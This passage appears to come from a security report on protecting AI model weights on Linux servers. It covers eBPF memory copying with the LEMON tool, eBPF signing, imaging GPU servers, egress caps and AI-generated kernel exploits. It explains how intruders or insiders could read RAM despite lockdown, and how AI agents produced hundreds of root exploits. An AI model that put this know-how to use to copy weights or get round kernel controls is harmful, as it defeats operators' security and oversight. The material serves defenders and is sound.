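3. The kernel translates accepted bytecode into machine code.
4. The ordinary program attaches the result to a hook, a point at which the kernel will run it. Some hooks report events such as a file being opened. Others come just before a security decision, where the eBPF program can refuse the operation.
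5. The eBPF program stores its results in maps, data structures in kernel memory that ordinary programs can also read.

An eBPF program can call only a fixed set of helper functions, one of which reads kernel memory. Tracing tools need this helper to follow pointers from one kernel data structure to the next, and those addresses aren't known until the program runs. The helper therefore accepts any kernel address. If it cannot read the address, it returns an error instead of crashing the machine.

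### Why the verifier allows it

According to *Keel* (2026), a paper on checking eBPF programs by formal proof, the verifier ensures that a program is memory safe, has bounded control flow and always finishes. These properties keep a program from crashing or corrupting the kernel, but they do not limit what data it can obtain. A program that uses the helper to read `ffff888140000010`, the direct map address of the model weight in the earlier example, is as safe by these rules as one that looks up a file name.

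LEMON therefore does not depend on a flaw in the verifier. Such flaws are a separate danger. *Keel* reports 13 previously unknown bugs in an experimental addition to the verifier, some of which could make the kernel accept unsafe programs.

Kernel developers knew the read helper was a risk when they wrote the 2019 lockdown patch for eBPF. In an early version of the patch, in *bpf*, Howells (2019) credits the idea for the restriction to Alexei Starovoitov, an eBPF maintainer. The restriction applies only in confidentiality mode, so LEMON can work in integrity mode without bypassing lockdown.

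### What LEMON copied

LEMON has two parts. An ordinary program decides which ranges of System RAM to copy. A small eBPF program reads them through the helper and returns the contents in a map. The ordinary program then saves the contents or sends them over the network.

Very little of LEMON runs in the kernel, so it depends on few details that change between kernel versions. Most distribution kernels include a description of their own data structures, which lets the same eBPF program adapt to each kernel as it loads. LEMON can use that description but also has a build that works without it. Oliveri and colleagues say the oldest version LEMON supports is Linux 5.5, released in 2020, on both x86 and 64-bit ARM.

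The researchers tested LEMON on a physical machine with 32 GB of RAM, the same Ubuntu 24.04 system in integrity mode that AVML had copied. LEMON made full copies of its memory at speeds close to those of the older tools. It also copied the memory of two Android 14 phones, a Samsung Galaxy A15 and a Google Pixel 6a, after the researchers had rooted both.

The paper lists LiME and AVML as unable to run on hardened Linux systems, although its timing results for this machine include both. LiME would have needed a signature that the machine trusted. The accurate, narrower claim is that LEMON needs neither a trusted signature nor a kernel file that exposes memory. This still matters to defenders because two of the main precautions against the older tools don't work against LEMON.

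| Requirement | LiME | AVML | LEMON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Kernel module | Ordinary program | Ordinary program with a small eBPF program |
| Privileges | Root or close to it | Root or close to it | Usually root, in the best case two capabilities |
| Headers of the target's kernel | Yes | No | No, in its portable builds |
| Signature | Where the kernel insists on signed modules | No | No |
| What the kernel must offer | Module loading | `/proc/kcore`, `/dev/crash` or an open `/dev/mem` | eBPF with the read helper, and a full list of kernel symbols |

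### Two capabilities instead of root

In the table's best case, LEMON needs only CAP_BPF, which permits loading eBPF programs, and CAP_SYSLOG, which can give access to kernel addresses. Oliveri and colleagues write that in practice LEMON usually needs root, partly because systems hide those addresses by default.

Their count of required capabilities may be one too low. According to *BPF signing* in the Linux kernel documentation, loading a program requires CAP_BPF plus any capability its type needs, and on standard kernels tracing programs also need CAP_PERFMON.

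Even three capabilities are far less than root, and a careful administrator might give them to a monitoring agent so that it need not run as root. An intruder who took over the agent could perhaps copy the weights without ever becoming root. Operators should protect such an agent, its updates and its configuration as strictly as a root account. They should also check which services hold CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a much broader capability that includes the powers of both CAP_BPF and CAP_PERFMON.

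### Blocking the helper or the programs that call it

Confidentiality mode disables the read helper even for root, and LEMON's developers list it as one of the conditions in which their tool fails. Enabling this mode is the simplest remedy on a server whose monitoring works without the helper.

Limiting who may load eBPF programs is less disruptive. Linux has a setting that stops ordinary users from loading them, and every model server should have it on. The setting does not affect root or services with the right capabilities, so to restrict those, the operator needs a Linux security module with a rule on loading. Such a rule is easy to write for a model server, because only a few known services load eBPF programs, mostly at startup. The rule could also allow only certain program types, such as those for networking, but the operator would then have to check which helpers those types can call.

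An operator that compiles its own kernel can remove the helper. The lockdown patch Garrett posted in August 2019 placed its check in the kernel's tracing code, where the helper is defined. A kernel built without eBPF tracing should therefore lack the helper but still run eBPF networking programs. Building without eBPF altogether is safer but disables networking software such as Cilium.

LEMON also needs the kernel's full list of symbols, which depends on a build option. Turning that option off would stop the published tool but would not fix the problem, because the helper would still read any address that another program supplied.

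### Why eBPF programs were hard to sign

Requiring signatures on eBPF programs, as integrity mode already does for kernel modules, would be the obvious way to stop LEMON. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *eBPF lockdown* (2020) proposed this for integrity mode but acknowledged that nobody had yet written any code. The Linux developer news site LWN (2021) reported that any sufficiently privileged process could still load any program that passed the verifier.

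Software on the machine modifies an eBPF program after the developer signs it and before the kernel loads it. It fills in the numbers that identify the program's maps, which differ on every run, and adjusts the offsets of fields in kernel data structures, which differ between kernels. Either change invalidates a signature on the original bytecode, and the developer cannot sign the final version because it depends on the machine.

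KP Singh's solution, which developers accepted for Linux 6.18 in 2025, is to sign a second eBPF program, called the loader. The loader contains nothing that depends on the machine. It carries the real program as data, makes the necessary adjustments inside the kernel and loads the result. In the current design, described in the Linux kernel documentation, one signature covers both parts:

signature = Sign(loader's instructions followed by loader's data)

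Before loading, the ordinary program freezes the data so that no other program can change it, and uses a hash to tie it to that loader. The kernel then checks the signature, and loading fails if it is invalid. Otherwise, the kernel records that the signature is valid and which keyring (set of trusted keys) it used, and the verifier examines the loader like any other program.

### The dispute over the loader

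Singh's first version signed only the loader's instructions, which included a hash of the data. The loader checked the data against that hash when it ran. *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected* (Alden, 2025) describes the argument that followed. Blaise Boscaccy of Microsoft wanted the kernel to check everything before it consulted the security modules, because otherwise a module could record a load as successful before it failed. Paul Moore, who maintains the security module framework, agreed. Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting archive: once the kernel has verified the archive, it does not need to verify each file extracted from it.

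Singh repeatedly asked which security policy required the change. Moore had no single case in mind and answered that users should be free to set their own policies. Singh was right about blocking LEMON, because a rule that refuses every unsigned program would stop an unsigned copy of LEMON under either design. Boscaccy's objection was stronger for audit records, since an investigator needs to know which programs actually loaded.

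Boscaccy continued with a separate security module, Hornet. *Reintroduce Hornet LSM* (Boscaccy, 2026) presented it in May as a way to give security-sensitive users strict audit trails and assurance that only authorised programs load. On 2 June, Torvalds refused to merge it because the eBPF developers had rejected it and it was causing conflicts with other code (Torvalds, 2026, *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*). Two days later, he told Moore that he had to go by the maintainers' opinions because he was not competent to judge between the two ways of verifying a chain of hashes.

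The eBPF developers then adopted much of what the critics had asked for. In *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*, Borkmann (2026) argued that the original chain of hashes was sound, but proposed on 2 July that the kernel verify the loader's data before consulting any security module. The kernel's documentation now describes this version.

### Signatures are still optional

None of this stops LEMON by default. According to the Linux kernel documentation, without a further rule "an unsigned program loads exactly as before". The kernel records whether a program has a valid signature, but a security module has to refuse programs without one. The documentation names IPE, an existing module that enforces rules about trusted code, as a candidate, but says no such module does this yet. For now, an operator has to write the rule as an eBPF program and attach it to the hook that the kernel calls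 before loading other eBPF programs.

The rule must also specify which keys to trust. The kernel can check a signature against a keyring that the caller supplies, and root could put its own key there and sign LEMON with it. According to a patch processed by syzbot, an automated kernel testing service, such a keyring carries no trust by itself. The patch adds one reserved for eBPF. In *shirudo*, slides on a new security platform, Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki say this keyring is empty and sealed at boot unless a boot parameter opens it so that the system can add a key. Operators should protect that parameter in a signed kernel image, for the same reason they protect the one for confidentiality mode.

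As with kernel modules, a valid signature does not show that a program is harmless. If an operator signs a general tracing program that reads any address it is given, that program can be used to read memory as LEMON does. Operators should check programs for this capability before signing them.

The signing requirement also means that vendors of monitoring agents have to supply signed loaders, or the operator has to sign the agents' programs itself and re-sign them after every update. Tools that compile a new program for each query will not work, because nobody can sign those programs in advance.

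### Shirudo and the value of eBPF to defenders

A rule written in eBPF also has to withstand a root user, who could try to detach it. Shirudo, an open-source platform that OpenAI and Cisco launched on 23 November 2026, is designed with this problem in mind. Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo* describes it as a rewrite of Tetragon, an eBPF security tool from 2022. Shirudo's main purpose is to protect running machines from known flaws until their owners can install patches.

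In Fastabend and colleagues' design, Shirudo starts early in the boot and checks every eBPF system call, including root's. It labels its own files and programs so that other software, even running as root, cannot change them. If applied strictly, the same check would block an unsigned copy of LEMON. But the signature does not cover attaching a signed eBPF program to its hook, which an ordinary program still has to do, and signed loaders do not yet support every program type. A company should have its own testers try to disable Shirudo as root before relying on it to protect weights.

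The same slides show what defenders would lose by banning eBPF. Cloudflare reboots its servers on a four-week cycle, but it used eBPF to protect all of them from CopyFail, a serious kernel flaw from May 2026, within 26 to 30 hours. In a first experiment with Shirudo, language models wrote detectors for 489 known vulnerabilities, and 317 of the detectors loaded, passed a health check and passed tests that reproduced the flaw. Only 30 have led to verified mitigations so far, and many of the others would need broader blocking with worse side effects.

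Fast protection of this kind matters on a model server because an intruder can use a kernel flaw to reach memory regardless of the rules on eBPF. Some of Shirudo's protections attach to kprobes, which confidentiality mode blocks, so an operator may not be able to use both in full. A company that depends on those protections could reasonably stay in integrity mode, remove `/proc/kcore` and accept only signed eBPF programs. Otherwise, confidentiality mode is the better choice because it has been in the kernel since 2019 and doesn't require the operator to write and defend a new rule.

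### The forensic case for leaving the route open

Oliveri and colleagues built LEMON for investigators who arrive after an attack and have neither a trusted signing key nor the kernel's headers. In a simulated case on the Pixel phone, a suspect read contact details in a password manager and then closed it. The researchers recovered the details from RAM, although the phone's storage held them only in encrypted form. They call this a toy example, but it supports their point that examining the disk alone can miss evidence.

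This is a good reason to leave the read helper available on most servers. Root can already read most of the valuable data there, and the helper gives the owner a way to investigate an intrusion nobody prepared for.

The owner of a host that holds model weights, by contrast, knows in advance that someone may attack it, and can keep a signed copy of LiME offline or arrange for hypervisor snapshots. The paper lists the need for preparation as a drawback of reading memory from the firmware or the management controller too, but this is a much bigger problem for outside investigators than for a company with its own servers.

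Leaving the eBPF route open on these hosts mainly helps people who arrive unprepared, including thieves. If the operator accepts only signed eBPF programs, it could in principle sign its own build of LEMON and release it only with a second person's approval, as with LiME. It should also log every eBPF program that loads to another machine. Unfamiliar programs would rarely load on a model server after startup, so the operator could investigate each one.

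## Imaging a large GPU server: coverage, time and consistency

LiME, AVML and LEMON access memory in different ways, but all three copy only the ranges that the kernel lists as System RAM. On a laptop, those ranges hold nearly everything an investigator would want, but a server that runs a large model keeps much of its data in GPU memory. The server also has so much RAM that copying it can take hours, and its memory keeps changing during the copy.

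NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a current example. According to its user guide, it has eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, about 2.3 TB in total, as well as two Intel processors and 2 TB of RAM, expandable to 4 TB. Its operating system is based on Ubuntu 24.04, the release on which Oliveri and colleagues timed all three tools.

### What the image contains

The DGX B300's CPUs and GPUs have separate memories. The kernel treats GPU memory as belonging to a device, so the tools skip it. A full image is therefore about 2 TB and omits the 2.3 TB on the GPUs, including their working data and any weights stored only there.

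How the server loaded the weights largely determines whether they are also in RAM. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, so that its 1 TB fits in both the GPUs' memory and the server's RAM. If the model server reads the file in the usual way, Linux may cache all of it and keep the copy until something else needs the space. An image made weeks later could then contain every weight. If the model server bypasses the cache, the image may contain only leftover load buffers. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage moves data from the drives to the GPUs without using host RAM, but the data still has to pass through RAM if the CPU must decrypt the file first.

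Several layers of software create buffers during loading, so documentation alone will not settle the question. An operator can test this by loading a dummy model with recognisable values on a test server, imaging the server's memory and searching the image for those values.

Root may still be able to read weights that are only on the GPUs by other means, such as the GPU driver.

### When the kernel treats GPU memory as its own

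NVIDIA's GH200, GB200 and GB300 combine GPUs with the company's own Grace processors, and Vera Rubin is a newer system of the same type. In these systems, a fast link lets the CPU and GPU address each other's memory directly. NVIDIA's *Understanding Memory Management on Hardware-Coherent Platforms* describes two ways for Linux to handle this.

One is NUMA mode. NUMA (non-uniform memory access) is the standard arrangement for machines whose memory is in several places, some slower to reach than others. Linux calls each place a node, and in NUMA mode the GPU's memory is a node that Linux can allocate like other RAM. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM) Whitepaper* (2025) warns that the kernel may use this memory to cache files, or to satisfy a request when memory would otherwise run out.

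Neither document discusses memory images, but the kernel probably adds GPU memory to its direct map as a result and includes it in `/proc/kcore`. An image could then contain the weights on the GPU, which an image of a DGX B300 would miss. The result may depend on the tool, because Linux lets a driver register memory under a longer label than "System RAM", and a tool that looks for exactly "System RAM" would skip that memory.

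The other is driver-managed mode, which NVIDIA calls CDMM. The GPU nodes remain visible but report zero memory, and the NVIDIA driver allocates the GPU's memory itself. The kernel then has no GPU memory to list, so an image should leave out that memory and any weights in it. This is a side effect, because NVIDIA recommends the mode mainly for performance and for Kubernetes, which many companies use to distribute containers across servers. In NUMA mode, Kubernetes counts GPU memory as system memory, and a container can allocate memory on GPUs not assigned to it.

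CDMM can also leave weights in host RAM. When a program allocates memory through ordinary Linux calls, CDMM never moves that memory to the GPU, so the GPU reads it over the link. A model server that stores weights this way keeps them in System RAM the whole time it runs.

| Location of the weights | Separate GPU memory (DGX B300) | Grace system, NUMA mode | Grace system, CDMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Missed | Probably included | Missed |
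| Memory from ordinary Linux calls | Included | Included, but may move to the GPU | Included |
| Linux's file cache | Included | Included, but may be on the GPU | Included |

In October 2025, NVIDIA's default was NUMA mode, except in Kubernetes deployments that used its GPU Operator with a recent driver. From driver R615, CDMM is the default on all these systems. It became the default one release earlier on the DGX Station GB300, a workstation, according to NVIDIA's *Mixed Coherency Environment*. Two servers with identical hardware may therefore run in different modes only because one has an older driver. Operators can read the active mode from `/proc/driver/nvidia/params`.

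The 2025 white paper also notes that CDMM did not yet support MIG or vGPU, two features for dividing a GPU among several users. Operators who chose NUMA mode for that reason should check whether they still need it.

Root can change the mode, but this takes effect only after a reboot or a full reload of the driver. All work on the GPUs has to stop before a reload, so operators should investigate an unexplained one as they would an unplanned reboot. CDMM also doesn't stop kernel-mode code from mapping the GPU's memory, because the hardware still allows it.

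Separate memories will remain common. NVIDIA's newer eight-GPU server, the DGX Rubin NVL8, still uses Intel processors.

### How long the copy takes

On the physical test machine with 32 GB of RAM, Oliveri and colleagues found that all three tools used the full speed of the disk, 4 gigabits per second (Gb/s), and the two that can send an image over the network, LiME and LEMON, used the full 1 Gb/s of the connection. Bandwidth therefore set the pace:

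time in seconds = memory in gigabytes × 8 ÷ speed in Gb/s

Imaging 32 GB of memory would take 64 seconds to disk and 256 seconds over the network. At the same speeds, 2 TB would take about 67 minutes to disk and 4.4 hours over the network.

LEMON took 19 percent longer than the other tools to write to disk because it waits until the drive has stored all the data. The difference disappeared when the researchers turned this step off. LiME and AVML may finish while part of the image is still in RAM and not yet on the drive, so a responder who cuts the power immediately could lose that part.

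A large server has faster connections than the test machine. The DGX B300's 10 Gb/s management port could carry 2 TB in 27 minutes, and one of its 400 Gb/s storage ports could in theory carry it in 40 seconds. The tools would probably not keep up with the faster port. LiME and AVML copy 4 KiB at a time, or nearly 490 million pages for 2 TB. LEMON copies 2 MiB at a time, or about 950,000 pieces, but has to pass each one through an eBPF map. The test disk ran at only 4 Gb/s, which hid this overhead, and Oliveri and colleagues did not test anything faster. The figure of 67 minutes is useful for planning a response, but defenders may have less than an hour to stop an intruder.

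An intruder may be able to store memory images on the server at first, since its eight cache drives hold about 30 TB, enough for several. Network monitoring alone would miss this copying.

### What a cap on outbound traffic changes

A cap on outbound traffic can greatly delay data leaving the company, though it does not slow copying to a local drive. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" as one of more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. These controls limit the rate at which data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Because a full set of weights is so large, stealing it should produce unusual traffic, which security systems can block. Anthropic did not publish a figure for the limits, but it expected them eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very difficult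 to get the weights out before being detected.

The table shows how long different amounts of data would take to transfer at several speeds. The 200 GB column represents a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each. The two lowest speeds are illustrations, not any company's known limits.

| Speed | 32 GB of RAM | 200 GB of weights | 2 TB of RAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 26 seconds | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes |
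| 4 Gb/s (test disk) | 64 seconds | 6.7 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s (test network) | 4.3 minutes | 27 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 7.1 hours | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 3 days | 19 days | 185 days |

Operators should base the cap on the size of the weights, because most of a memory image is other data that a thief does not need to send. The cap also has to leave enough time to notice the transfer and stop it:

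highest safe speed = size of the weights in bits ÷ time needed to detect and stop the transfer

If a security team needs a full day, the cap has to be below 18.5 Mb/s for the 200 GB model but could be as high as 93 Mb/s for a 1 TB model. Larger models are therefore easier to protect this way, as long as normal traffic grows more slowly than the weights. An intruder who spreads the transfer over weeks may not trigger a speed-based alarm, so operators should also track total volume.

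RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent of the weights' size per year is much stricter. For the 200 GB model, that is 10 GB a year, or about 317 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, the company could send its users about 80 tokens per second in total, and a single busy eight-GPU server can produce more than that. This limit is better suited to research systems or very large models with few users.

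The cap on outbound traffic has to cover every network route out of the server. On the DGX B300, that includes the main network ports, the host's management port and the remote management controller's own port. A traffic cap can't stop someone from carrying out a drive, which is a reason to restrict physical access and encrypt anything written to the cache drives.

A cap at the edge of the secured environment does not have to slow the company's own responders, because they can send an image at full speed to a storage server inside that environment and analyse it there.

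### Why the copy is not a snapshot

A tool usually copies pages in order of physical address while the kernel and other programs keep running, so the image combines pages from different moments. Forensic researchers call a copy atomic if it is indistinguishable from one made in a single instant.

The weight in the earlier example is about five gibibytes into RAM, so a tool running at 4 Gb/s would copy its page about 11 seconds after starting. If the model server's page tables were 1.5 tebibytes into RAM, the tool would reach them about 55 minutes later. If the model server restarted in between, the image would contain the old process's data and the new process's page tables. An analyst who followed those tables might mistake the old data for the new process's memory.

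Oliveri and colleagues measured the effect on two virtual machines, because a hypervisor can pause a virtual machine and save an atomic copy of its memory. Each had four virtual processors and 8 GB of RAM. One ran little more than the Linux kernel, a command shell and the acquisition tool. The other ran an Ubuntu desktop with a web browser and a PDF reader.

The researchers started each machine, waited ten minutes for it to settle, saved its state and made an atomic copy. They then restored that state, ran one of the tools and compared the tool's image with the atomic copy byte by byte. They repeated this ten times for every tool and output method.

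On the minimal machine, images written to disk differed from the atomic copy by an average of 230 MB, or 2.68 percent of memory. The three tools' results were within 5 MB of one another. Images sent over the network differed by less than 10 MB, under 0.2 percent, even though they took longer to make. On the desktop, both figures were roughly ten times higher, which implies that about a quarter of the bytes differed when the tools wrote to disk.

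Writing a memory image to disk changes more of the memory being copied than sending it over a network, because Linux first caches disk output in RAM. In *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025), Oliveri and Balzarotti counted the pages the kernel wrote to while LiME copied the memory of a machine with 1 GiB of RAM. The kernel wrote to about 95 percent of all pages during an ordinary disk copy, but to only 488 pages, or 0.2 percent, during a network copy.

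The 95 percent and 2.68 percent figures come from different experiments and measure different things. A page that changes after the tool has copied it causes no error in the image. On a nearly empty machine, the kernel often overwrites zeros with zeros, which causes no error either. The 2.68 percent figure is therefore probably too low for a model server whose RAM is full of real data.

Linux can also write to some file systems without caching the output. This reduced the number of altered pages by up to 99.8 percent, but copying took up to 100 times as long. Oliveri and Balzarotti recommend a kernel module that sends the image over the network. They expected programs outside the kernel to cause more inconsistencies, because AVML led the kernel to write nearly twice as much data as LiME did. The later comparison only partly supports them, since AVML's disk images were about as accurate as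 LiME's, but LiME did better than LEMON over the network.

### Errors in the kernel's own records

The harm a wrong byte does depends on where it is, so a count of differing bytes cannot measure the harm. A wrong byte in a picture is harmless, but one in a page table can send an analyst to the wrong part of memory. Oliveri and Balzarotti therefore tracked the structures that forensic tools rely on. They recorded a virtual machine's execution and replayed it, noting each change to these structures and when LiME copied each page.

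The machine had 4 GiB of RAM and ran Ubuntu 22.04 with a browser, an office suite, an email program and a PDF reader. After 30 minutes without user activity, LiME copied the machine's memory to an emulated USB drive. The researchers made ten images this way, at an average of about nine minutes each.

All ten images contained errors in the page tables of ordinary programs, and six also had errors in the kernel's page tables. The total per image ranged from 3 to 569. In two images, some of one program's page tables pointed to another program's memory. In one of these, the email program and the office suite seemed to contain pages from the software that manages the graphical desktop. An investigator could mistake those pages for injected malicious code.

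On average, 22.56 percent of the kernel's records of running processes also had at least one inconsistency in the fields read by Volatility 2, a widely used analysis program. Some pointers led to unrelated data, which an analyst may notice. Others led to the right structure as it was at a different moment, which looks plausible and is very hard to detect.

Oliveri and Balzarotti regard these results as a best case. Their method could simulate only one processor core, the machine was idle, and three quarters of its memory was free. More RAM spreads related structures farther apart, so more time passes between copying one and the next. A busy server with 2 TB of RAM and dozens of cores should therefore give worse results, but an experiment on 4 GiB is not enough to calculate its error rate.

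### Why weights should suffer less

Neither study imaged a model server, so the consistency of the copied weights has to be inferred. During normal serving, a model server writes the weights to memory once, while loading them, and afterwards only reads them. A page of weights therefore has the same contents whenever the tool copies it.

The kernel's records change whenever programs start, stop, open files or request memory. Oliveri and Balzarotti's results fit this explanation. They left the list of loaded modules out of their detailed count because it changes so rarely that inconsistencies there are exceptional. Among the structures they counted, they found inconsistencies in more than a fifth of the process records but none in the records of users' privileges, which seldom change.

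Even if the weights do not change during the copy, the image may contain some pages twice or miss them entirely. This can happen because Linux sometimes moves a page in memory, for example to bring it closer to the processor that uses it. Pages that the GPU driver has locked in place for transfers do not move. Cached files are less likely to stay in memory, because the kernel can discard them when it needs space, and an image written to disk competes with them for the same cache. A restart or a switch to a new model during the copy also changes the weights in memory.

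An intact page is also less useful if the record of its position is wrong. Page-table entries for memory that stays in place should rarely change either, but a single error near the top of the page tables can affect a huge range of addresses. With the four-level tables common on x86 servers, one top-level entry covers 512 GiB, enough for the whole 200 GB model. If that entry were wrong, the data would still be in the image. In Oliveri and Balzarotti's study, the only analysis plugin with no inconsistencies searched memory for what it needed instead of following pointers.

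Inconsistencies are therefore unlikely to ruin a stolen copy of the weights. They are a bigger problem for the company's own responders, who need the fast-changing records to find out what an intruder did. A hypervisor snapshot avoids the problem if the model server runs in a virtual machine. On a physical server, responders can stop user requests to the server before they start copying its memory, send the copy over the internal network, and check surprising results against logs kept on other machines.

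## Kernel exploits: what an intruder keeps after every restriction

STRICT_DEVMEM, module signing and kernel lockdown are checks the kernel makes on requests, using data in its own memory such as the list of System RAM, the trusted public keys or the lockdown level. They restrict root but cannot stop an intruder already in kernel mode, who can read memory without passing through these checks and can change the data they rely on.

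This argument is sound but easy to take too far. Many kernel flaws give an intruder much less than free use of kernel mode. Some leak only a few bytes from a memory location the intruder cannot choose, which is useless for copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights. The intruder also needs a flaw that works on that server. The restrictions on root will stop most attackers if such flaws are rare and expensive, but will mostly just add a step to the attack if they are cheap.

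### Two ways to become root

In a local privilege escalation, someone with a limited account gains root's powers. Root is enough to control most servers, but on a server with lockdown, it also matters how the intruder became root.

Some kernel flaws let an intruder alter something that root's programs rely on, such as a file. The intruder becomes an ordinary root user, but the kernel's code and data are unchanged, so lockdown still blocks the same requests. Other flaws corrupt the kernel's own memory. An intruder who becomes root through one of these has usually gained some ability to change kernel memory, and may be able to extend it enough to bypass lockdown.

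On a standard distribution kernel with Secure Boot, the difference is small. Integrity mode leaves `/proc/kcore` and eBPF reads open, so either kind of flaw lets an intruder copy nearly all of RAM. The difference matters on a server that has closed those routes and stores no module signing key, where an intruder with root alone needs a second flaw to copy physical memory.

### Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

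Three sets of Linux flaws became public within two weeks in spring 2026, and all of them appear to give root only.

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic code, came first, on 29 April. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* (2026) lists all major distributions with kernels released since 2017 as affected. The flaw lets an ordinary user write to the kernel's cached copy of any file they can read, and become root if that file is a program that runs with root's privileges. The security company Theori found it partly with an AI tool, which needed about an hour and a single prompt, according to the bug bounty company Bugcrowd.

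Copy Fail does not help an intruder get an altered kernel module past a signature check, because the kernel checks the bytes it is about to load, including any changes to the cached copy. Lockdown should therefore still block the altered module.

Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* notes that the attack never changes the file on disk, so standard disk forensics would miss it. A memory image made before the next reboot could show the altered copy of the file.

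Dirty Frag followed on 7 May. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) describes flaws in the kernel's support for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic, and for RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system. Some people call Dirty Frag "Copy Fail 2" because it resembles Copy Fail. Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) appeared the next week in the same networking code. FOSS Force (2026), a Linux news site, describes it as another way to corrupt the file cache and credits William Bowling and the V12 Security team with finding it.

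Red Hat's advisory gives root as the result and does not discuss lockdown. The root-only label is therefore inferred from the flaws' effects, and a later exploit could prove it wrong. Sources also differ on which flaws attackers have used. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists attacks with Copy Fail but none with Dirty Frag, while Techzine reports attacks with both.

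### GhostLock

GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) is more serious for a locked-down server. Nebula Security found it with its AI tool VEGA and disclosed it in July 2026. The flaw had been in the kernel's code for managing locks (which stop two tasks from changing the same data at once) for about 15 years. It means the kernel can keep using memory after releasing it for other purposes.

GhostLock can corrupt kernel memory, cause a crash or let an attacker execute code of their choice, according to Linux Magazine's *New Vulnerability Discovered in Linux Kernel*. OSG (2026), a research computing organisation, also warned its members of possible code execution. Neither source describes a test against lockdown. Operators should still assume that anyone who has successfully exploited GhostLock can read the direct map, whichever lockdown mode is on.

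The cloud security vendor Aviatrix cites 97 percent reliability for the exploit. That is high for a flaw of this kind, and it matters because a failed attempt to corrupt kernel memory can crash the machine and alert its owner. The exploit also works inside a container without special capabilities, according to Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root*. On a shared GPU server, a customer confined to one container could therefore reach another customer's model.

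| Flaw | Part of the kernel | Effect | Lockdown afterwards | Protection without a new kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | Cryptographic code | Changes cached files, which gives root | Probably holds | Block the interface |
| Dirty Frag | IPsec and RxRPC | Changes cached files, which gives root | Probably holds | Block three modules |
| Fragnesia | IPsec | Changes cached files, which gives root | Probably holds | Block the same modules |
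| GhostLock | Locks | Corrupts kernel memory, which gives root and possibly kernel mode | Unreliable | None |

### What Mythos Preview could do in April

RAND's 2024 report treated unpatched flaws as routine for well-funded attackers. AI models have since made them affordable for many others.

Anthropic published the first detailed evidence on 7 April 2026 in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave a new general-purpose model a program's source code in an isolated container and asked it to find a security flaw. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file. Without human help, the model produced working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater privileges on Linux and other operating systems.

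Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning.

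Carlini and colleagues report that one run found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, and the whole search of about a thousand runs cost just under $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings.

### OpenAI's 948 routes to root

OpenAI measured the cost for Linux more directly in *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026. It describes an automated system that finds kernel flaws, builds exploits for them and drafts patches. OpenAI ran the system in mid-October with a model it had not released.

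One group of AI agents selected the most promising parts of the kernel, and another searched them for flaws. Other agents tried to trigger each suspected flaw in a virtual machine with tools that detect memory errors, then tried to turn the confirmed flaws into working attacks. The fullest account of the numbers is *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026), which is in Russian.

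| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Code selected | 5,034 sections with 2.8 million lines, about 7 percent of the kernel |
| Suspected flaws | 2,308, found in 12 hours |
| Flaws reproduced | 1,724, or 74.7 percent, in 30 hours |
| Demonstrated information leaks | 291 |
| Working exploits that gave root | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |

The run cost $1,213,430 in model usage, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI had tried the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), that run produced 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The cost per flaw fell by more than half in three months, although kernel developers had been fixing flaws throughout.

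The average is a fairer guide to an attacker's costs than the $50 OpenBSD run because it includes failed attempts. It leaves out the cost of staff and of model access, which outsiders did not have. But an attacker needs only one exploit and doesn't need the patches.

OpenAI's researchers also found that, in an early version of their tests, 20 of 200 successful attacks had reached root through a flaw other than the one under test. They tightened the procedure and removed duplicates before arriving at 948.

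Antipov does not say how many of the exploits would defeat lockdown. The agents confirmed flaws with memory error detectors, so many of the 948 probably corrupt kernel memory, as GhostLock does. If so, they are useful to insiders as well as outsiders, because an administrator with root can use any flaw that an ordinary user can reach, and some that only root can reach. An insider could then get past lockdown on a server with an unpatched kernel for a few thousand dollars.

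Multiplying 948 by 14 to extrapolate from the 7 percent figure to the whole kernel would probably give too high a total, because the agents chose the code most likely to contain exploitable flaws. The rest of the kernel should have fewer per line, though it is unlikely to have none.

### What the costs mean for defenders

The 948 exploits described in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) worked on an ordinary Linux distribution with its usual protections on. Those protections include one that places the kernel at a random address and another that stops the kernel from running code in a user program's memory. In *ExploitGym*, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn known flaws into attacks, models also succeeded in a meaningful share of cases with common defences enabled.

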